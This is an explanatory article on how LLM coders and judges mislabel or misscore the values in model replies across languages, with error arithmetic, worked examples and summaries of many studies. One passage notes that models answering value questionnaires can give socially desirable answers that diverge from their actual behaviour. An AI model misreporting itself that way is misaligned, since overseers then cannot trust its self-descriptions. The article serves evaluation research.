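# Language and Cultural Bias in Coding the Values That Language Models Express

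## How values are coded from a model's text, and where language enters

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, expresses values whenever it answers a question that has no single right answer. A reply about whether to leave a steady job, for example, will favour security, ambition or the family's wishes, even if it names none of them. Researchers who want to describe these values collect many replies and label each one for the values it shows, which social scientists call coding. People used to label replies by hand, but nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them, so many studies now use a second language model.

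The model under test writes the replies, and a second model, the coder, reads and labels them. Many papers call the coder a judge. It labels expressed values, which are normative considerations that a text states or shows. These labels make no claim about what the model holds inwardly. Most coders were trained mainly on English text. If a coder reads Hindi less well than English, or reads it differently, a study can report a difference in values between the two languages that comes entirely from the coding. The same difficulties apply to studies that instead code stance, meaning whether a text is for, against or neutral on a named matter.

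Giving a model a questionnaire takes less work than coding its text, and many researchers do it, but the answers predict little about the model's replies to real queries. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open-source models and found that two versions of one values questionnaire gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation fell to about 0.3 when they compared the questionnaire rankings with one based on how likely the model was to produce various value-laden replies to real queries. Questionnaire items tend to reveal which value they measure, so a model can give the socially desirable answer. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire for language models about traits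 such as caution and wordiness. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.09 with human ratings of their actual replies, while human raters and model judges correlated at 0.51. Song and colleagues avoided labelling open-ended replies because they considered it too error-prone, and instead used a fixed set of replies that human raters had already tied to particular values.

### From prompts to a value profile

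Researchers usually start by prompting the model under test and collecting its responses. They give the coder a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and examples, and the coder labels or scores each response. The researchers then add up the results to get a value profile, which shows how often the model expressed each value, overall or in each language.

Most of the judgement in coding goes into writing the codebook. The codebook in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements in five languages, defines four categories and gives sample phrases for each: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise and confirmation. It excludes technical content that only an expert would recognise as contradicting the user. The team started with seven categories and reduced them to four because annotators could not tell the finer ones apart. *Observational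 Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which used language models to repeat the text coding of earlier political science papers, had to reconstruct codebooks from the articles because most of the original studies had not published theirs.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, April 2025) took a more open-ended approach on a far larger scale. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They collected 700,000 conversations that users had with Claude during one week of February 2025 and used a small Claude model to filter out those that were mainly factual. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to code the remaining 308,210.

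The study counts something as a value if it is a "normative consideration" that seems to shape the assistant's answer to a subjective question. In practice the coder had instructions to look for four things:

- places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user act on them;
- values the assistant promotes through its own choices and framing;
- considerations it adds that the user had not raised;
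- cases where it redirects a request, and what the redirection implies.

The coder wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and then named each value in one to four words, without a fixed list to choose from. This produced 3,307 distinct values, with an average of four value mentions per conversation. The team grouped the values by similarity into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5. Practical values were the largest of the five groups, with 31.4% of all value mentions, followed by epistemic (22.2%), social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%). The most common labels were "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, and "professionalism", which appeared in 22.9%. Many other labels were rare, and Huang and colleagues give "filial piety" as an example.

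### One reply, several codes

In an invented case, a 30-year-old woman tells the model under test that a firm abroad has offered her a job. The model congratulates her and adds, "Before you accept, sit down with your parents and hear what they think."

A coder could label this care if they think the advice spares the parents a shock and keeps them close to their daughter. They could label it deference to authority if they think parents are entitled to a say in a large decision, even an adult child's, or family loyalty if they think such decisions belong to the family as a whole. The sentence is consistent with all three labels, so the coder has to supply a reason why grown children consult their parents, and people in different places would supply different reasons.

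Using an existing framework narrows the choice of labels but doesn't remove the problem. Two frameworks from psychology are common in this literature. Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgement grows out of a few basic kinds of intuition. Its classic version lists five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. People and cultures weigh these differently. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values describes values as broad goals that guide people across situations. Its best-known version lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite.

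Under moral foundations theory, the advice to the daughter could fall under three of the five foundations. Under Schwartz's theory, it could count as benevolence (concern for people close to you), conformity (including honouring one's parents) or tradition. An open-ended coder like Anthropic's might label it "filial piety", or "open communication", which fits none of these readings.

Something similar happens in a real example from Huang and colleagues. A user demands proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant sets out the disagreement among scholars and recommends asking a qualified one. The coder notes respect for "religious authority and expertise" in its reasoning, but its final labels are epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. The labels omit authority, so anyone who later counts them will not know that the coder had noted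 it.

### Measuring whether a coder is right

Researchers evaluate a coder by comparing its labels with reference codes, which are the labels that native speakers of the language assign to the same texts. They summarise the comparison with two statistics.

F1 combines two kinds of success. Suppose native speakers find family loyalty in 80 replies, and the coder applies that label to 50 replies, 40 of which are among the 80. The coder's precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 40/50, or 0.8. Its recall, the share of true cases it found, is 40/80, or 0.5. Then:

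F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.62

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and either low precision or low recall pulls it down. With several categories, researchers often report macro F1, the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, in which a rare value counts as much as a common one.

Cohen's kappa deals with agreement by luck. If native speakers find filial piety in 2 replies out of 100, a coder that never uses the label will agree with them 98% of the time. Kappa takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

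kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

That coder scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), which examines how models adapt mathematics word problems to other cultures, reports a score between these extremes. Its two human annotators agreed on 91.0% of items, for a kappa of 0.859, which implies that they would have agreed on about 36% by chance. Their kappa was highest in Bengali, at 0.909, although neither of them is proficient in the language. The task was to record visible changes to the problems, so it did not demand fluency. Still, kappa measures only whether two coders agree, and they can agree on a mistake.

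*Pushback in a Haystack* reports these statistics for each language. In English, two native speakers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, and the coder, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed with them at 0.78. In Yoruba, the native speakers agreed with each other at 0.89, but the coder agreed with them at only 0.67. The coder's drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is a safer comparison than its gap with the Yoruba speakers, whose 0.89 is probably too high because annotators for languages other than English corrected a lead annotator's labels on an English translation.

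For the human check in *Values in the Wild*, six reviewers read the coder's output on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They thought of the values they would have named themselves, then judged whether the coder's labels covered these and whether its reasoning inferred too much or too little. They approved the output for 79 of the 80 conversations (98.8%, with a margin of 3.3 points). This is an easier test than having reviewers arrive at the same labels independently, because a reviewer who would have written "family loyalty" might well approve "care for family". Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another, which they list as a limitation.

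They also do not say which languages the 80 conversations were in. The full dataset was not limited to English, so some may have been in other languages, but they report no results by language, and 80 conversations would be too few to do so. The 98.8% is therefore not evidence that the coder reads Arabic or Hindi as well as it reads English. This gap matters more now than in 2025 because Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) compares twenty languages using the same list of values.

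Anthropic had tested the underlying software in other languages, but on an easier task. In *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the software sorted conversations written by Claude in 15 languages into 20 broad topics. Its accuracy was 95.4% in English and 92.7% in Georgian, the lowest of the 15. This task was easier because it takes much less cultural knowledge to tell a question about investments from one about theology than to tell whether a response expresses care or deference.

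### The four places where language enters

Language can affect the result through the text, the instructions, the codebook and the coder's training data. Anyone who codes text in several languages makes a choice about each of these, deliberately or not. A coding route is one combination of these choices.

Replies in two languages differ in ways that have little to do with values. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude's replies to the same prompts in six languages. The French replies ran about 30% longer than the German ones, and a coder that lists every value it finds will probably find more in a longer text. Claude also avoided references to local customs and institutions, and its replies read like translations of English templates. So a Hindi version of the advice to the daughter could express an English sentiment, and a coder could wrongly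 read Indian family norms into it. If researchers translate the replies into English before coding, they change the text again.

The instructions to the coder may be in English or in the language of the text. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) had six models label the same posts and news reports for human rights violations and attacks on human rights defenders, changing only the language of the instructions. F1 barely changed for the four stronger models, with a standard deviation across instruction languages of 0.028 or less. For the weakest, Mistral-7B, it was 0.147. Individual decisions can change even when F1 is steady. Claude Sonnet 4's decisions differed significantly from those it made under English instructions in 83% of the comparisons, though the differences were small. These were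 yes-or-no questions about events such as killings and torture, and value labels leave more room for interpretation. Mixing languages may work best. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, English instructions with example phrases in the language of the text scored up to 0.04 higher in macro F1 than instructions in a single language.

A codebook reflects the language of the people who wrote it, including in what counts as an instance of a category. In that study, the lead annotator marked some adjectives as praise in English translation, including *praxisnah* ("practical") and *bildhafte* ("vivid"), but neither German annotator would have labeled them that way. *Values in the Wild* has no fixed categories, but it records values as short English keywords, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives. More detailed coding instructions seem to reduce differences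 between languages. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), the gap in accuracy between Gemini 3.1 Pro's best and worst languages was 16.3 percentage points with definitions alone and 10.6 with a fuller rubric, which is still a large gap.

The remaining factor is the coder's training data, which researchers can change only by switching coders. With definitions alone, GPT-5.2's accuracy in the same study varied by 26 points between languages. The pattern was also hard to predict from a model's name or maker. Claude Opus 4.5 did well in Urdu, but its successor, Opus 4.6, did poorly, even though it was among the steadier models overall. Qwen 3.5 Plus, a Chinese model, was weak in English but did better than any other model in Thai. The study attributes such differences to the mix of languages in each model's training data, which is likely but untested. A good average score, or a good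 score from last year's version, is therefore poor evidence of how well a coder will do in a particular language.

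## How coding errors create or hide a difference between languages

A coder that makes more mistakes in Hindi than in English may or may not produce a false difference between the two languages, depending on which mistakes it makes. It can miss a value that a reply expresses, which lowers the reported share of replies with that value, or it can label a value that isn't there, which raises the share. These two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, and how much they do depends on how common the value really is.

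### From the true share to the reported share

Take a single value, such as deference to authority, in a single language. Three numbers determine what share of replies the coder will label with it:

- p, the true share of replies that express the value, as native speakers would judge it;
- s, the coder's hit rate, or recall, on those replies;
- f, its false-positive rate, meaning the share of all other replies that it labels with the value by mistake.

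The coder's labels come from both groups of replies. It catches a fraction s of the replies that express the value, which contributes s·p. It also labels a fraction f of the rest, which contributes f·(1 − p). The reported share, q, is the sum:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the standard way of solving it for p. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. An imperfect coder's two kinds of error cancel out when p equals f / (f + 1 − s). The coder overstates shares below that point and understates shares above it. In the paper's example, s is 0.9 and f is 0.3, so the coder overstates every share below 75%.

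Most values are rare, which makes false positives especially damaging. If 2% of replies express filial piety, a coder that catches all of them but also mislabels 5% of the others will report 6.9%, more than three times the true share. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found that ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 applied most of the study's 19 codes too often when labeling interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Sociologists coded secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT coded them about 3 times as often. Current models are much better, but the same arithmetic applies to any coder that still makes mistakes.

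### Equal and differential error

The formula can also be written as q = f + (s − f)·p. If the coder has the same hit rate and the same false-positive rate in both languages, f drops out when researchers subtract one reported share from the other:

reported gap = (s − f) × true gap

A true gap of 20 points shows up as 17 when s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, and as 10 when s = 0.70 and f = 0.20. When s and f are the same in both languages, coding errors shrink a real difference but cannot create one. They also cannot reverse one as long as the coder does better than guessing.

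When the hit rate or the false-positive rate differs between languages, which is called differential error, the reported gap between them can be wrong in either direction. Researchers who look for a difference often assume that coding error only makes their results more cautious. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call this a widespread misconception. The assumption holds for simple comparisons in which the errors are unrelated to the groups being compared.

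Two invented cases show how. In both, 30% of the English replies express deference and the coder reads English well.

| | True share (p) | Hit rate (s) | False-positive rate (f) | Reported share (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.305 |
| Hindi, coder labels too much | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.430 |
| Hindi, coder labels too little | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.305 |

Suppose the coder mistakes polite Hindi forms of address for deference. The model is equally deferential in both languages, but the coder reports deference in 43% of Hindi responses and 30.5% of English ones, a false gap of 12.5 points. False positives add 17.5 points to the Hindi figure and 3.5 points to the English one, a difference of 14 points. The coder also misses more of the real deference in Hindi, which reduces the gap by 1.5 points.

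Suppose instead that the coder recognises deference in Hindi only when the reply states it explicitly. Half of the Hindi replies express deference, but the coder reports 30.5%, the same as in English, so the real gap of 20 points disappears from the results. If the true Hindi share were 40%, the same error rates would give a reported share of 25.6%. The model would then seem about 5 points less deferential in Hindi than in English, although it is actually 10 points more deferential.

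Real coders make errors this large. When Nemkova and colleagues tested models on human rights reports, GPT-4.1-mini missed about 45% of the true cases and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others, rates close to those in the second Hindi case. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B had false-positive rates above 80% when the instructions were in Lingala or Burmese. Only the instructions changed language, so these figures show how large the errors can get, but not how they differ between texts in different languages.

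Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, documents a reversal with real data. The paper compares two models instead of two languages, but the arithmetic is the same. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from a benchmark with an answer key, so their true accuracy was known. Gemma was 4.8 points ahead. When a judge model, Mistral Large, scored the answers, Gemma was 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (s − f = 0.09) than for Qwen (s − f = 0.38).

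A second judge from another developer put Gemma 11.5 points behind, so comparing the two judges would not have exposed the mistake. Judges from the same family are an even weaker check on each other. *JABER* (2026), which covers quality control for data labelled by people and models, warns that shared training data and prompts can lead judges to make similar errors.

### Why more data and good accuracy don't help

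Collecting more replies reduces random variation in q but does not change s or f. In the case where the coder labels too much in Hindi, 100 replies per language would give a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 26 points for the gap, and a careful researcher would not claim a difference. With 10,000 replies per language, the interval would be about 11 to 14 points, and the researcher would wrongly report a difference when the true gap is zero. Lee and colleagues point out that coding more text removes only the sampling uncertainty. Researchers also need more human labels to learn how often the coder errs.

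A single accuracy figure for all languages can hide the problem completely. In that same case, the coder labels 93.5% of the English replies and 78% of the Hindi ones correctly. Its overall accuracy would be 86% on a validation set split evenly between the languages and 92% on one that was nine-tenths English. The coder that labels too little in Hindi would score 84% on the evenly split set. A reader could not tell from these overall figures that one coder creates a false difference between the languages and the other hides a real one.

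A coder can be equally accurate in two languages and still create a false difference between them. Suppose 30 of 100 replies in each language express a value, and the coder makes ten mistakes per language. If it misses ten replies that express the value in one language and wrongly counts ten that don't in the other, it reports rates of 20% and 40%. Its accuracy is 90% in both languages, and its F1 scores are similar, at 0.80 and 0.86. Researchers therefore need to know the hit rate and the false-positive rate in each language.

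TeBlunthuis and colleagues show that a classifier can have high overall accuracy and still produce misleading results. Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, was 92% accurate on a set of English news comments, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. In an analysis using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but with human labels there was no detectable relationship. They also reviewed 48 studies that used automated text classifiers. Most (85%) reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for misclassification.

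The type of coding error affects how to interpret *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026), which compared stereotypes in English and Swahili completions using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the coder. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng had no reference data on bias in both languages, so they tested the coder on social media posts about stress, which they had machine-translated into Swahili. Its accuracy was 90.3% in English and 82.3% in Swahili. They infer that their study probably understates the differences between the languages, because the coder picks up less nuance in Swahili.

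That would follow if the extra errors all narrowed the gaps, but an accuracy figure cannot show that they did. They found that stereotypes in GPT-5.2's completions about race and ethnicity rose from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. If the coder made errors on stereotypes as often as it did on stress, it was wrong about 9.7% of the English completions and 17.7% of the Swahili ones. At the extreme, with only misses in one language and only false positives in the other, these errors could move the gap by 27 points in either direction. The real increase could be larger than 12 points, or there could be none. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of neutral wording in Gemini's stereotypical completions doubled in Swahili. They suggest that Gemini writes less expressively in Swahili, but a coder that misses emotional tone in that language could produce the same result.

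### Controls that come from the same coder

People who write to a chatbot in Hindi may ask about different things than people who write in English, and may express different values. Researchers often control for these differences statistically, which in effect compares replies to similar requests. Anthropic's study of twenty languages controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed in each conversation. Claude labeled all three through the same process it used to label its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded the values, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

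Even perfect controls would not remove differential error in how the replies are coded. If the coder mistakes Hindi politeness for deference, it will do so in replies about careers, marriage and everything else, so comparing Hindi career advice with English career advice reproduces the false gap within that topic. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), which examines disagreement between language models used as coders, states more generally that a regression on coded labels is unbiased only if the errors average zero for every combination of the other variables.

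Errors in the controls can also create a gap. In another invented case, Claude replies warmly to 60% of warm users and 20% of other users, whatever the language. Half of the Hindi users are warm, compared with a fifth of the English users. Controlling perfectly for users' warmth would remove the difference between the languages. But suppose the coder labels half of the warm Hindi users as not warm and makes no other mistakes. Out of 100 Hindi users, it then labels 75 as not warm, although 25 of them are warm. Claude replies warmly to 15 of those 25 and to 10 of the other 50, so the rate in this group is 25 out of 75, or 33%. Among English users with the same label, it is 20%. The 13-point gap that remains after the control comes entirely from the coder's mistakes about Hindi users.

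Using one coder for both sides of the conversation can also produce correlated errors. If the coder mislabels the same Hindi courtesy as warmth in both the user's message and Claude's reply, the two labels will be correlated even when neither side is warm. Claude will then appear to mirror its users, and the analysis will adjust for the user's warmth by the wrong amount. This adjustment may remove some of the false difference between languages or distort the comparison further.

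Similar problems occur outside chatbot research. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) describes software that identifies whether children or adults are speaking in recordings. When the software mistakes some women's speech for children's, it detects more speech by children as women speak more, so the two amounts seem related even if they aren't. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification* (2024) used a model to label whether patients smoked and corrected for its errors before using smoking as a control. The correction assumed that the error rate did not depend on patients' other characteristics, which the paper acknowledges may be untrue. In a study of values, the equivalent assumption would be that the coder interprets users equally accurately in every language.

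None of this shows that Anthropic's controls failed. The company also tested the coding on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, although The Decoder reports that Anthropic could not rule out some remaining bias. Researchers can also estimate how much coding error would overturn a finding. The main variable in *RAW* (2026) is a model's judgement of whether a chatbot refused a request. *RAW* repeated its analysis with an independent classifier, then calculated how much mislabelling linked to the outcome would reverse each result.

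### Scores instead of labels

Some coders give each reply a score, such as 1 to 5 for deference, instead of a yes-or-no label. The simplest form of differential error is then a shift of the whole scale in one language:

reported score = true score + shift + random error

Random errors average out over many replies, but a consistent error in scoring one language does not. If the coder adds 0.4 points to the score of every Hindi reply and nothing to the English ones, equally deferential replies will differ by 0.4 points however many the researchers collect. If the Hindi replies are actually 0.4 points less deferential, the same error will make the languages look identical. An error of the same size in both languages cancels out when the languages are compared. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes scores that are consistently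 higher than those of human annotators as an example of systematic error.

Researchers often validate a coder's scores by correlating them with human scores, but correlation cannot detect a constant shift. A coder that scores every Hindi reply 0.4 points too high still ranks those replies correctly, and its correlation with native speakers' scores could be a perfect 1. To find the shift, researchers have to compare the coder's average score with the native speakers' average, or have the coder score the same content in both languages.

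A coder may also avoid high and low scores. If it does so only in Hindi, strong positions will look milder there than in English. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of models as annotators for social science, describes a comparable "neutrality bias" that can make public opinion look less polarised than it is. Other models err in different directions, so the audit warns that switching coders partway through a project may reverse the researchers' conclusion even if their analysis stays the same.

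The size of individual errors matters most when researchers sort scores into categories. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026), models rated the severity of depression in dialogues. DeepSeek-R1-8B's wrong scores in English always fell within the correct severity category. In Bengali only 23% of its wrong scores did, and the rest put the person in the wrong category.

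## Testing whether a coder treats the same text alike in every language

When a coder finds more deference in a model's Hindi replies than in its English ones, it is unclear from the totals whether the replies differ or the coder treats the two languages differently. In a parallel-text test, the coder reads the same replies in several languages, so any systematic difference in its labels must come from the coder or the translation.

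### Running the test

The test has four steps:

1. Collect replies like those the study will code, including some that express the value and some that don't.
2. Translate each reply into every language, and have bilingual readers check that the versions mean the same.
3. Have the coder label each version separately, with the same codebook and instructions, so that it never sees two versions side by side.
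4. Compare the labels reply by reply, then compare the totals for each language.

It also helps to code the English versions twice, because some labels change even when the text doesn't.

Suppose a coder reads 200 replies in English and in Hindi translation. It finds deference in both versions of 52 replies, only in the English version of 8, only in the Hindi version of 32, and in neither version of the remaining 108. The label changes for 40 replies, a flip rate of 20%. The coder reports deference in 30% of the English versions and 42% of the Hindi ones, a shift of 12 points. If the 40 changes had split evenly, the flip rate would still be 20% but there would be no shift. A shift is the bigger problem for a study that compares totals between languages. McNemar's test can be used to check whether the imbalance between the 32 changes in one direction and the 8 in the other is larger than chance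 would produce.

Researchers can run these tests without reference codes, since they need to know only that the right label is the same in both languages. But a coder can pass by making the same mistakes in every language.

A coder can also pass by coincidence. Suppose its hit rate is 0.90 in English and 0.76 in Hindi, and its false-positive rate is 0.05 in English and 0.11 in Hindi. If 30% of the test replies express deference, it will report 30.5% in both languages. But if only 10% of the replies in a study express deference, it would report 13.5% in English and 17.5% in Hindi. If 60% do, it would report 56% in English and 50% in Hindi. Researchers can catch this by counting label changes separately for replies that express the value and replies that don't. They need reference codes in only one language to do this, because the same codes apply to the translations.

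### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, ran this kind of test on quality scores. They used a translated set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. The translated set first appeared in *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which reports that the team used Google Translate, had people evaluate the output, and removed prompts with several translation errors or with concepts specific to English. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, however, describes the translations as professional human work.

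Four general-purpose or specialist language models, which the study calls prompted judges, scored each answer from 1 to 5. Four reward models also scored the answers. A reward model outputs a single number for how good an answer is, and developers use it to train chatbots. Zhou and colleagues analysed only the scores for the worse answer in each pair, because those scores were more spread out. That left about 400 answers per language for each model.

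| Language | Prompted judges, average score (1–5) | Reward models, standardised average |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The prompted judges scored the same answers half a point higher in Hindi than in Italian. Differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight models. Zhou and colleagues single out Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic as generously scored, and English, French, Italian and Spanish as strictly scored. The averages support this only roughly, since Arabic had the ninth-highest average of the 23 languages with the prompted judges, behind Greek and Persian, and Italian was in the middle of the range with the reward models.

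The shift also depends heavily on the model. For chat answers, Aya Expanse scored Hindi 0.11 points above Italian, while M-Prometheus, the only one of the four judges built specifically for multilingual evaluation, scored it 1.16 points above. Two reward models based on Llama had fairly similar patterns across languages, with a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation for some other pairs of models was close to zero, so a shift measured for one coder is a poor guide to another's. Zhou and colleagues found the same general pattern in two further judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, both well behind today's best models. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scored languages ranged from 0.55 to 1.28 points.

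The prompted judges were given instructions in the language of the answer, so the shifts in their scores could come from the instructions, the answers or both. A phrase such as "absolute quality score" may suggest a different standard once translated. The reward models had no instructions and their scores still shifted, which shows that the language of the prompt and answer alone can shift scores.

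### Why accuracy hides the shift

Developers usually validate such models by checking how often the models score the better of two answers higher. Like correlation, this check misses a constant shift, because adding half a point to both scores doesn't change which is higher.

The shift matters once someone applies a cutoff. Zhou and colleagues set one at the middle of each model's scores and counted how many answers passed in each language. For the reward models, the gap between the highest and lowest pass rates reached 43 percentage points on the harder chat questions and averaged 33 across the four kinds of question. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA, picked the better answer to safety prompts 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, yet 23% of the English answers passed the cutoff, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

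One of those prompts asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the premise and the worse one accepts it. Skywork-LLaMA ranked the two answers correctly in both languages, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so that answer passed only in Ukrainian.

To give a yes-or-no label for deference, a coder has to apply something like a cutoff for how much deference counts. If it needs less evidence in Hindi, it will report more deference there. Having the coder choose the more deferential of two replies would not reveal this difference, even if it got every comparison right.

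Only part of the difference between languages is a uniform shift. Subtracting each language's average score closed about 61% of the gap in pass rates. In the scores that remained, about 19% of the variation came from particular answers scoring differently in particular languages. Some of that variation may reflect translations that changed the answer.

### How much uncertainty explains

Languages with less training data get higher scores, which is surprising because models usually handle them less well. The reward models' average scores rose as a language's share of web pages fell, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models apply a lower standard in languages where their judgments of good writing are less certain.

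To test this, they measured each answer's total improbability according to the language model underlying the reward model. Languages with more improbable answers received higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Other measures of uncertainty, such as the disagreement among five judgements of the same answer, gave correlations between 0.43 and 0.73.

The main measure has a weakness because models split Hebrew into more tokens, or short pieces of text, than English. For one reward model, the total improbability was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but the average per token was almost the same. Zhou and colleagues argue that the average hides real difficulty, because a harder language also has more tokens. The measures that do not use token probabilities strengthen their case, though most of these correlations come from a single model each.

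Uncertainty also leaves much of the pattern unexplained. In 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and question type, language still helped predict scores after accounting for how improbable the answers were. Within a single language, more improbable answers tended to score higher on reasoning questions, but two of the four reward models tended to score them lower on chat. The study therefore shows that uncertainty and generous scoring occur in the same languages, but not that one causes the other. Researchers have to measure a coder's shift directly because they cannot work it out from the coder's uncertainty.

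### Agreement on individual answers

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether a model gives the same verdict on the same answer in every language. They used five models and five tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and summarisation, with 25 languages in all. The instructions were in English. Every answer was the correct reference answer from an existing dataset, so a perfect judge would accept them all or give each one 5 out of 5.

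They treated each language as a rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They report an average of about 0.3, but their results for individual models and tasks average lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Agreement with English was higher for European languages. For Spanish and German, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 on reading comprehension, while Llama 3.3's verdicts on mathematics in Telugu had almost no agreement with its English ones (0.002).

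These figures understate how consistent some of the models were. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in reading comprehension, but its kappa was only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, verdicts in two languages would agree about 95% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 implies that they agreed on about 96% of the answers. Llama 3.3 had a kappa of 0.07 on the same task but accepted only 79% of the answers, which implies agreement of about 69%. The same effect will appear with any rare value, so a parallel-text test should report the flip rate as well as kappa.

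Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa on reading comprehension from 0.25 to 0.32. Adding detailed criteria for each grade then lowered it to 0.22. This seems to conflict with *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, in which a fuller rubric narrowed the gap between languages. Fu and Liu suggest that models already know how to grade common tasks. Models are less familiar with a codebook of values, so detailed criteria may help more there.

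Fu and Liu recommend having several models vote. When they combined Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, the majority verdict was more consistent across languages than the worst of the three models in eight of ten comparisons, but more consistent than the best in only two. Voting protects researchers who don't know which model is weakest, but those who have run a parallel-text test could usually do as well by choosing the most consistent model. Voting also cannot remove an error that all three models share.

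### Choosing between two answers

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction better than the other. GPT-4.1 mini translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, then chose the better answer or declared a tie.

Switching the language changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts. Reversing the order of the English answers changed about as many (9.3% to 15.0%), so many of these verdicts may be close calls that any small change would reverse. But the changes did not balance out, since all four judges were most accurate in English and lost between 2.7 and 6 points of accuracy in Chinese. Some of that loss could come from the translations, which no bilingual reader checked. A translation that corrects a mistake in the worse answer would make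 a judge look less accurate than it is.

Yin also showed the judges the same good answer in English and in Chinese. They rated the two versions a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. Otherwise, all four judges chose the Chinese version more often.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found a preference for English instead. They used 11,478 exam questions in English and 14 professionally translated versions, and had seven judges choose between a right and a wrong answer. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than guessing. The gaps between languages were smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics.

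In a second experiment, one answer was in English and the other in another language. A judge favours English if it is more accurate when the right answer is the English one. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English, despite instructions to ignore the language of the answer. When the question was in the other language, results varied by judge. Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus almost always favoured the other language. *Fairness or Fluency?* also examined whether judges simply prefer text that is more predictable to them. Predictability explained part of the preference, but the language itself still had an effect, which was strongest for Yoruba.

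### When the content is only similar

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, kept the prompts constant instead of the text. Six models wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and English from the same settings for industry, problem and length. GPT-5 mini scored the conversations. Chung and Freienthal reasoned that any change in its ranking of the six models between languages would come from faulty scoring.

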